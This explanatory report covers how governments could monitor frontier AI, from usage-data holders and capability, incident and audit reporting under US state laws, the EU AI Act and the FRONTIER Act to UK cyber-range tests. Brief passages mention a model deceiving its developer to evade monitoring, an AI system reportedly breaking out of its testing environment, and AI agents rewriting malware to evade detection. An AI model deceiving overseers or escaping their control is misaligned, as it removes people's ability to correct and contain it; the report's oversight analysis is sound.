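# How governments could monitor frontier AI: reports on model capabilities and access to usage data

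## What can a government monitor, and who holds the information?

Government monitoring of frontier AI means collecting information about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. A government can ask the companies that build them what the models can do, particularly whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. It can also ask for usage data, which shows what people and businesses do with the models. This data ranges from the total number of requests in a month to the text of one conversation.

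In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for asking developers about their models' abilities. They warned that dangerous abilities can turn up unexpectedly in a new model, that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is out, and that capable models spread fast. They wanted developers to register with regulators and report to them. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, pointed out that governments mostly did not know whether courts or utility companies in their own countries were using AI. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, added that tests before release cannot fully predict what follows, partly because people extend what a model can do by connecting it to other tools. Monitoring after release is still a young field. NIST (2026), the US standards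 agency, ran three workshops on it and organised the resulting report around gaps, barriers and open questions.

### Who sees a request

A request to an AI model often passes through several companies. The developer trains the model. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company that rents out computing, runs it on servers. The application provider builds the product that people open, such as a chatbot or a language-learning app, and the user is the person, company or public body that uses it. The application provider receives the user's question, may add its own instructions, and forwards everything to the host, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The application provider and the host therefore both handle the text. The developer handles it only if it is also the host or the application provider, or if a contract gives it a copy. Stein and Dunlop also count people who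 are affected by an AI system but never use it, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter turns down on a model's advice. Company logs are unlikely to show what happened to these people.

It is easiest to tell who holds the information when a developer runs its own chatbot. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, as Stein and colleagues note, though it may rent servers from a cloud company. It has the test results, the account details and the conversations, so a government that wants any of them knows which company to ask.

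Monitoring is harder when people use a model through another company's product, because the information is split between companies. Duolingo, for example, built a version of its language app on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI processes what learners type, but its customer is Duolingo, which has the learners' accounts. A separate company may also host the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer doesn't see the logs, prompts or answers.

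A change of contract can change who holds usage data within months. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under Anthropic's current *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, AWS holds the retained data, and under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS staff may read conversations that automated filters have flagged. A government demand for those records that was addressed to Anthropic in June would have needed to go to AWS by November.

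Providers do not always keep the requests they process. Many business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a normal limit of 30 days for other businesses that connect their software directly to its models, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its rules. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero retention from its strongest models, explaining that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variants of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to businesses who described customers' "almost allergic reaction" to the change.

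Both companies have since moved toward arrangements in which the customer stores the conversations and the AI company's software scans them there. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that would give OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic opened its counterpart to public testing in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that its alerts go to the customer's own security staff and contain neither prompts nor responses. If a criminal misuses a bank's AI account under such an arrangement, the full record may exist only at the bank. Some information may still exist elsewhere. Under its existing zero-retention contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for signs of misuse, so a company can sometimes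 count suspicious requests whose text it no longer has.

Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable machines can then download and run this open-weight model without asking the developer. If the user rents the machines from a cloud company, that company is the host and processes the requests. If the user owns the machines, the user is the host, and no other company receives any data. Stein and colleagues expect hosts of this second kind to be small and scattered, which would make data about their use hard to collect at scale. Forlini found that businesses have been turning to open-weight models because they want control of their data. Running these models takes more technical work, and they are sometimes weaker. The developer can still tell a government how the model did in tests before release, but it can't supply users' conversations because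 it never receives them.

When a developer uses its own models, including models it has not released, it has all the information about that use, but no customer, cloud company or member of the public is in a position to notice anything and report it.

### From an ability to a harm

A dangerous ability does no damage by itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps that lead to harm: someone develops a system, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a harmful event follows, and that event has wider consequences. For monitoring, it helps to treat safeguards as a separate step. These are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account bans.

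A cyberattack carried out with a model's help can make a hospital lose its patient records only if several conditions are all met. The model must be able to find a weak point in the hospital's network and write the code to exploit it. A criminal must get access to the model, through a paid account, a stolen password or a download, and ask for help. The safeguards must then fail, perhaps because the criminal has split the job into pieces that each look like routine maintenance. Finally, the code must work. Accidents follow a similar path without the criminal. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may break into a database that its user never asked it to touch.

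Each link between attempted misuse and a successful attack needs separate attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals try 1,000 times in a year to get a model's help with a break-in, 2% of the attempts get past the safeguards, and one in ten of those ends in a successful attack. The expected result is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1, or two successful attacks. A more skilled model might double the last factor and bring the total to four. A tenfold rise in attempts would instead bring it to twenty, and no test of the model would detect that rise.

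*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods for estimating the risks of complex systems, describes how analysts can work forward from a capability to the harms it might lead to, or backward from a harm to its sources. Governments do both and need different documents for each.

### Four kinds of information

The least intrusive document is the capability report, a developer's account of what a model can do, usually with results of tests for dangerous abilities. It need not include anything customers wrote. In the cyberattack example, it would give the share of simulated networks that the model broke into, how much human help it needed, and perhaps how often testers got around the safeguards. A government can have this information before anyone outside the company has used the model, but it would have to infer the steps between the test results and an attack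 on a hospital. The testers may also have missed something, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's abilities emerges after release.

An incident report notifies a government that a specified harmful or dangerous event has happened. It traces the harm back to its cause. For example, it might describe when an attacker used a model to copy a hospital's patient records, why the filters missed it, and how the company responded by closing the account. The report includes information about the attacker and the victim but not about other users. Undetected attacks produce no reports, and under most definitions failed attempts don't either. Stein and colleagues also note that it is difficult to decide what counts as an AI incident. If the attacker used a model for one afternoon of a three-month operation,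 it is unclear whether the hospital or anyone else would file a report.

Aggregated usage data are statistics on many users or conversations that are meant not to identify anyone. They can help a government estimate how many people have access to a model and how many try to misuse it. Anthropic, for example, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It does not break these totals down by the reason for the ban, so nobody outside the company can work out how many bans had anything to do with hacking. A supervisor interested in cyberattacks would want a monthly count of requests for help with breaking into computer systems and the share that the model refused. Even that count would be hard to interpret, because it rises both when criminals try more often and when the company gets better at spotting them. Stein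 and colleagues also warn that requiring a company to report its misuse figures gives it a reason not to look too hard for misuse.

Statistics rank as more intrusive than incident reports because companies have to use a person or program to sort conversations by topic, including those of people nobody suspects of anything. This is true even if the finished table names nobody. The ranking is rough, since a detailed incident report can embarrass a hospital far more than a national total can.

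Individual usage records are the conversations, logs or account details of a particular user or customer, and they can reveal activity that the other documents do not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much an investigator can learn from them. The company tracked a group that it links to Russian espionage and identified more than 20 of its targets, many of them organisations in Ukraine. The group had used Claude to prepare phishing emails, run commands on victims' systems and sort the stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic could also tell which efforts had succeeded, including the copying of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components. It says that it passed intelligence to authorities where appropriate. This is the company's own account of operations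 it caught, and it does not indicate how many it missed.

The same publication shows that an account's owner may not be responsible for everything done through it. In one series of thefts, attackers stole the digital key to a company's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A government that had demanded the account's complete records would have received the attackers' traffic mixed with any from the company itself.

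### What the information is for

Governments collect information for several purposes, and the purpose determines how detailed the information must be, how quickly it must arrive and whether it must name anyone. For early warning, a rough figure is more useful than an exact one that arrives six months later. If a new model can break into ordinary networks, an agency that protects hospitals wants to know before criminals have the model or, failing that, in the first weeks after they get it. Capability reports suit this purpose best, supplemented by trends in attempted misuse, and names add little.

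Enforcement is directed at the company and involves checking whether it ran the required tests, described the results honestly and reported incidents on time. This is the job of a supervisor, a public official or body with continuing power to obtain information from a company and discretion over what to examine. The supervisor needs internal documents and some way to verify them, because a developer that writes its own report can make the results look better than they were. It might also need a small sample of flagged conversations to check the published refusal rate, but it does not need to know who the users were.

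National statistics are useless for investigating a single attack. Police who want to know who copied the hospital's records need an identified account and a record of what it was used for on particular days. They also need to act quickly, because if the provider deletes conversations after 30 days and its filters flagged nothing, the evidence will probably be gone by the time a hospital discovers the theft in the third month.

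Economic statistics require broad coverage. A ministry that wants to know which industries are adopting AI, and what happens to jobs there, needs figures that are comparable across companies and years, but it does not need them immediately. As a precedent from outside AI, Stein and Dunlop report that card companies supply the UK's Office for National Statistics with anonymised payment data. The US Census Bureau asks businesses directly whether they use AI. Such a survey can reach a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, which would not appear in any developer's or cloud company's figures.

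A government that collects conversations for one of these purposes could also use them for the others. Stein and Dunlop favour much more monitoring than exists today, but they warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is turning authoritarian. One option they mention is to limit usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would exclude private conversations, but it would also miss criminals who use ordinary consumer accounts.

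## What must developers report about capabilities?

As of December 2026, two laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, require developers to report on the dangers of their frontier models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent, although a bill is pending in Congress and some developers voluntarily let government scientists test their models. The three state laws let developers choose the tests, so a company can comply by summarising assessments that it designed and ran itself.

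### What a capability report contains

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an early, detailed list of what a developer could tell a government. The information on development and deployment covers current and planned training runs, including their computing power, data and training methods. It also covers the fields in which people use a model, the tasks it performs there, and "usage trends and statistics". The proposed capability report therefore included some usage data. The state laws that followed require only a statement of a model's intended uses.

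The rest of their list covers risks and how the developer handles them. It includes the results of safety tests before and after release, evidence of dangerous abilities, and incidents, including near misses. It also covers the model's safeguards, the company's security standards and how it screens customers. Only governments would receive the development information, because it contains trade secrets. Independent experts would receive the information on risks and safeguards, as would other developers that contributed their own reports.

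For cyberattacks, Kolt and colleagues would want evidence that a model can find a flaw in software and turn it into a working attack, write malware, deceive people with phishing messages or copy itself to other machines. For biology, they would want to know the test results, how many testers there were, what the testers knew, and what tools or extra training they gave the model. The report would also compare the model with methods that don't use AI.

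These details determine what a score means. Suppose a model broke into six of ten simulated company networks. The result is alarming if the model worked alone against active defenders, and much less so if the testers had pointed out the weak spots. It also matters whether the safeguards were on, and how a skilled person with ordinary hacking tools did on the same networks. A government that sees only the score can't tell whether the model gives criminals abilities they don't already have.

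A related idea from the same year, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, covers who should hear about a dangerous ability and in what order. A dual-use capability can help defenders as well as attackers. The idea copies a practice from software security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In the AI version, a developer or outside tester who found a dangerous ability would tell a coordinating government office, which would pass serious cases to the agency best placed to respond. For example, if a new model could break into power stations' control systems, a cybersecurity agency could help electricity companies fix the flaws before the developer released the model.

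Such a report would name the developer and the model, account for every test for dangerous abilities, list the safeguards in place or planned, and state how much computing power the training took. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, although Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report much of this to governments. Training plans can help an agency prepare for a model before it exists, but they are also what a competitor or a foreign spy would most like to steal, and the risk of theft grows with each office that holds a copy. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could give the most sensitive material only to some agencies.

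Kolt and colleagues warn that a reporting duty may also lead companies to test less rigorously, since bad results could harm their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. They propose legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and penalties for those that misreport through negligence or on purpose.

### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden made some of this reporting compulsory in October 2023 with an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on genetic sequences,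 the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Kolt and colleagues point out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter of any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about the model, its security and its test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never completed the rule. The state laws still use the 10²⁶ threshold.

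### Three state laws from one template

California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first law on frontier AI safety. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its analysis. New York's Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July; both laws borrow heavily from California's.

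| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Extra duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue test |
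| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
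| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws have two levels of duty, and only the upper one requires test results. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every company that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report gives the company's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. It can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish with a new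 model.

A well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and few customers would therefore not have to publish test results. It would have to report incidents, but under the New York and Illinois texts, only companies above the revenue threshold can be fined for failing to do so.

The computing threshold leaves out developers whose models fall below it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model without reaching the threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges part of this problem in its opening findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose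 catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Developers are much less able to avoid the laws by being based elsewhere, since Crowell & Moring read all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

The large developers must also publish a safety framework, which describes how they decide whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe and what they do if it does. Each developer sets its own thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But two companies may test for different things in different ways, so a state official who reads both summaries may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

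### What counts as a catastrophe

Developers must summarise test results only for catastrophic risks, which the laws define narrowly. A risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

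A criminal who uses a model to copy a hospital's patient records would rarely cause damage on that scale. Even an attack on many hospitals at once appears to fall outside the definition if the criminal directs the model at each step, because a human is overseeing it. The definition fits an AI agent that attacks on its own much better than it fits a tool used by a skilled hacker. Developers may publish tests of how well a model helps human attackers, but these laws don't clearly require them to.

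The definition of a critical safety incident, the event that triggers an urgent report, is also narrow. In the New York text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a spy could copy the weights of the most capable model without triggering a report. The same condition applies to a loss of control over a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only trigger that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

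The deadline for reporting a qualifying incident varies by state. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's 72 hours as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation. If lives are in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The report can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain description, which is enough to alert an agency but may not explain how the safeguards failed.

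### What stays confidential

A developer can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years, but neither the New York nor the Illinois act requires it to send that version to the state. Officials therefore see only the published version unless they obtain the full one another way.

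Some reports go only to officials, including incident reports and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Large developers normally send the summaries every three months. In California, the recipient is the Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). New York and Illinois exempt both kinds of report from their public-records laws. Each state will instead publish anonymised incident totals once a year, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, even the totals may have to be vague to conceal which companies were involved.

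From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can forbid copying or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

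Under the Illinois act, the auditor examines whether the company has published what it must, followed its own framework and put competent people in charge. This is more limited than a safety audit of frontier models, which is what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it. A company with a lax framework could pass by following it. An audit would still make it riskier to claim falsely in public that a test took place.

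New York has more room to adapt because its new office can write regulations, which could close some of the gaps without a new law. The office may consider requiring further information, such as follow-up reports after an incident or copies of the safety frameworks. The large developers will pay its running costs, so it needn't compete with other state agencies for that money.

### The European rules

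The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep them secure.

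A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool. A developer can decline to sign and prove its compliance another way, but CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories acknowledge in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", so the expected contents of a report are likely to change as testing improves.

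The main document under the code is the Safety and Security Model Report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, before putting a model on the market. The report explains which systemic risks the developer identified, how it analysed them and what it did to reduce them. The developer must then keep the report up to date. Because the report goes to a regulator, not the public, it can include test details that would be dangerous to publish. Researchers and journalists may see only a summary, or nothing if the developer judges that a summary would not help to assess or reduce the risk.

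The EU's incident rules cover much smaller events than the American ones. According to BCLP, developers have two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The hospital theft would probably qualify, if the developer learned of it and of its model's part in it. Commitment 9 of the code also requires signatories to set up processes to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Waiting for a victim to complain would not meet this requirement.

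The Commission can also go beyond what developers send it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the enforcement powers that began on August 2, 2026. The New York and Illinois acts give the offices that receive reports no power to test models themselves. Of the bodies that receive capability reports under these four laws, the AI Office comes closest to being a supervisor, because its staff can follow up when a developer's answer is unsatisfactory.

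### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation for now. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a group within NIST, access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Unlike written reports, these agreements let government scientists run tests themselves instead of trusting the company's description, and vary a test if the result looks odd. But a developer can decline to sign, and the agreements do not entitle the public to a report on each model.

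President Trump extended the voluntary approach in 2026. ArcaMax, a news site, reported that days before members of Congress released a draft AI bill in June, he signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no computing threshold and leaves the question to the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. The government could therefore review a model that reached dangerous abilities with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the state laws would miss.

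There is a good reason to keep some of a review secret. If a model has found a way through the defences of a widely used banking system, publishing the details would help attackers. The criteria for a review are less sensitive than its findings, though. If the criteria are secret, other scientists can't judge whether the tests were demanding, and voters can't tell whether a company released a model against the reviewers' advice. A developer might also advertise that its model had been through a federal review when the review had covered very little.

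### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and write the detailed rules.

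The bill sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents. A company enters the "large" tier if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government and report regularly on the risks of its internal use. The "very large" tier is for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

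The spending test is meant to account for the fact that a company can build powerful models long before it earns much from them. But a company must meet both conditions, so one with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. Companies in that tier must report the results of any risk assessment they carried out under their safety framework, even though the bill does not require them to have a framework.

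Companies in the top tier would have to admit an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Its staff would have access to unredacted records, systems and employees, and would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time. Like Illinois auditors, they would check whether a company has kept to its framework, but they would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed method for calculating this. A verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a catastrophic attack, and two competent organisations could easily disagree.

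The bill would broaden incident reporting considerably. Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, referred to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. If nobody was hurt, the state definitions would probably not cover such an event unless the model had also deceived its developer. The bill would very likely require the developer to report it within 72 hours, although the text doesn't define "loss of control" and companies might dispute its scope. The June draft had allowed 15 days.

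The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. This would cover at least some human-directed attacks that the state laws seem to leave out. The minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage remains, so the hospital theft would still go unreported.

Federal officials would receive more than the state offices do. A developer that redacts a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. A developer that released a model under confidentiality for security reasons could postpone publishing the report, but would still have to send it to the Under Secretary by the time of that release. Companies in every tier could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe as much as $30 million, compared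 with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

The system could weaken over time because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could eventually be trained with fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold. Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

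The main political dispute is over whether the bill should override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the override and objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Illinois, by contrast, forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a danger to the authorities. Whistleblower reports matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company left a bad test result out of its summary.

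LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on July 23, 2026. As of early September, it listed no further action. Unless Congress acts first, New York's 72-hour deadline will apply from January 1.

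## How much does a capability report reveal about risk?

A government can learn about a risk from a capability report before a model has harmed anyone. A hospital that learns early that models can break into poorly defended networks has time to repair its own. The report also exposes no customer's conversations, because testers can attack a fictional company with invented staff and secrets.

### The UK cyber tests of 2026

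The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave several such warnings in 2026. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Simpler tests use separate puzzles that each need one hacking skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

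A newer version of the same model did better and also got through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that had stopped every earlier model, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones too, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. That is useful for a government to know, because restricting a single company's model would not have contained the ability.

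The Last Ones imitates a small network with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for the model to find. Its protections include three separate systems for corporate, management and research accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators' sensitive work, and security software on the company's computers (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

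Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. AISI told the models to take control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, and gave them no further guidance.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
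| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (strong defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. Both models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

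AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests from November 10 to 13 and published the results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Part of the British government therefore knew about the ability before customers had the model. The NCSC has since told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

A misconfigured router in the test setup also helped the models. It let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they can reach internal services than of whether they can get past the outer defences. The error did not make the task easy, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

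Other features of the test also favoured the attacker. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. But the simulated company had no real employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, both of which make many real networks easier to enter. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A hospital's security staff could not use these results to estimate how likely an attack on their own network is to succeed, but they could reasonably conclude that good configuration alone no longer guarantees much security.

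AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Knowing this would have been at least as useful to a government worried about criminals who direct a model step by step.

### What a failed test leaves open

A successful test shows that a model can do something under the stated conditions, but a failed test does not prove that it can't. The testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or stopped too soon.

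Whether a model appears capable of a task can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a one-in-twenty chance (an invented figure) of breaking into a certain network on each independent attempt. It will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so testers who make ten attempts will more often than not report that it can't do the job. A criminal who makes 60 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At $168 an attempt, that would cost about $10,000. A report that a model failed is therefore close to useless unless it includes the number of attempts and the budget.

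Even successful results can understate what a model can do. AISI noted that a larger budget, a human guide or better scaffolding could all have improved the scores on Zero Energy. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and keeps track of its work. Anyone with access to a model can write new scaffolding after its release, so the model can gain an ability without itself being changed. The developer can also change a model without renaming it. Claude Mythos Preview kept its name between two rounds of testing on The Last Ones, but the newer version solved the range twice as often. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be luck, but luck can't easily explain why the newer version got through Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

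Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a capable model. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of frontier models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks. It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen, such as the model choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. This is a sensible approach, but the conclusion is a forecast supported by tests, and a reader who sees only the conclusion might mistake it for a measurement.

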